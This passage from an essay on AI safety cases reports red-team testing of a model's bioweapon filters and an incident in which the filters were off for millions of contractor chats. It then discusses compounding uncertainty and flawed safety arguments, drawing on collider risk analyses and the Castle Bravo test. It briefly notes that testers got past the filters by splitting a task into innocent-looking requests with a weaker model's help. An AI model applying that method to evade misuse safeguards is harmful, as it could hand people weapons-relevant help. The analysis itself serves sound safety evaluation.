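Anthropic also paid outside testers to try to get past the filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, though, its testers obtained an attack by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model to help. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

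When n independent attempts all fail, the highest plausible success rate is about 3 ÷ n, by a standard rule. For 6,700 attempts this is 0.045%, or about 450 successes per million attempts. Real attackers may do better or worse than the testers, and one who finds a working method can share it with thousands of others. Even a low success rate could therefore mean many successful attacks if enough people try, whereas an inability argument doesn't depend on how many people try.

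Safeguards can also be off when the developer thinks they are on. From May 2025 to April 2026, workers at Anthropic's data suppliers had 133 million exchanges with its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Testing how accurate the filters were couldn't have revealed that they were off.

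### Ten claims at 99% each

An argument from inability, like one from safeguards, needs many claims to be true at once. If ten independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

| Number of claims | Chance that all are true, at 99% each | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.5% |
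| 50 | 61% | 99.9% |

The first row has seven components, as does an example in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). The example covers one small part of Goemans and colleagues' template, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim is split into three, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each of the three claims needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, and a seventh component links the claims together. With invented probabilities between 60% and 90% for the components, the overall confidence is only 17%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for each component, and a full safety case would have many more components.

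The component claims may not be independent, since the same team and budget could be behind all of them. But if all ten must be true and each has a 1% chance of being false, the overall confidence is at least 90% however the doubts are related. Assuming independence gives about 90.4%, which is close to that minimum. If a single mistake would make all ten claims false, and nothing else could make any of them false, the overall confidence is 99%.

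A more serious objection is that the method penalises thoroughness. A developer that lists 50 assumptions gets a lower figure than one that lists 10 and silently relies on the other 40. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the framework Barrett and colleagues use, let reviewers raise the figure by hand to correct for this, which makes the result depend on the reviewer. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise using such figures mainly for less critical systems.

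Barrett and colleagues still find the exercise useful for deciding which doubts to resolve first. In their example, resolving a doubt about detection raises the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about shutdown raises it only to 20%. This ranking is more reliable than the 17% figure because resolving the detection doubt multiplies the total by 1.4 and resolving the shutdown doubt multiplies it by 1.1, whatever the probabilities of the other components.

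Murray and colleagues acknowledge that high overall confidence requires extreme confidence in every part. They think they can still make overall claims with high confidence by giving each input a range and running Monte Carlo simulations. That can work if the claim is weaker, for instance that yearly damage is very unlikely to exceed some large sum. But ranges don't make the ten claims any more likely to be true, just as ranges didn't change the mean of Carlsmith's premises.

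### When the argument itself is flawed

Being 90% confident in a safety case doesn't mean that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the model may be harmless even if the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two with the formula

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

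The report's own estimate could be badly wrong without changing the total much. If it were one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, and if it were one in ten million, the total would rise by only a tenth. But a tenfold error in either of the other two figures changes the total about tenfold, and both are mostly guesses. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues use retractions of medical papers as a guide. One study estimated that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. There is usually no comparable evidence about how high the risk would be if the argument were flawed.

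Their main examples are particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

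The argument turned out to have a flaw. Part of the case for safety was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space, yet the Earth and the stars are still here. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this isn't enough, because even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be living on one that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but until then the laboratory had been relying on a faulty argument.

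For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, the worry was black holes. A 2008 analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail:

- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they didn't, they could be dangerous at the collider but harmless when cosmic rays made them only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which physicists think unlikely.
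- If they did lose it, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a million, but if a single mistake could make all three wrong, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Shared mistakes are much worse for backup arguments than for a list of claims that must all be true. Levins made the same point about models that agree because they share an assumption.

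Ord and colleagues praised the analysis but didn't think it settled the matter. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to assume it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure could be correct if the physics is right, but nobody can be anywhere near that sure of the physics.

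The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 shows how an argument can fail even if every figure in it is accurate. The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the explosion yielded 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. More precise figures for the reactions in the model would have made them more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, a developer could test a model thoroughly on five routes to harm, miss a sixth, and wrongly conclude that the model is not capable enough to cause harm.

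One objection to Ord and colleagues' method is that a flaw in a report could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than estimated. They answer that when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. This reply works for the pencil, but not for a model that can write working attacks, because the mechanism there is well understood.

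The formula also shows why an inability argument that was good enough for a weak model may not be for a strong one. Suppose the risk of a catastrophic attack is 0.01% if the argument is sound, and the argument has a 10% chance of being unsound.

| Model | Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Strong | 5% | 0.51% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the total can rise about 27-fold while the argument and our confidence in it stay the same. If the argument for a weak model is wrong, the model probably still can't do much damage. For the strong model, running more of the same tests to reduce the 0.01% would hardly change the total. The developer would gain more by paying outsiders to look for routes it has missed, or by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the same assumptions.
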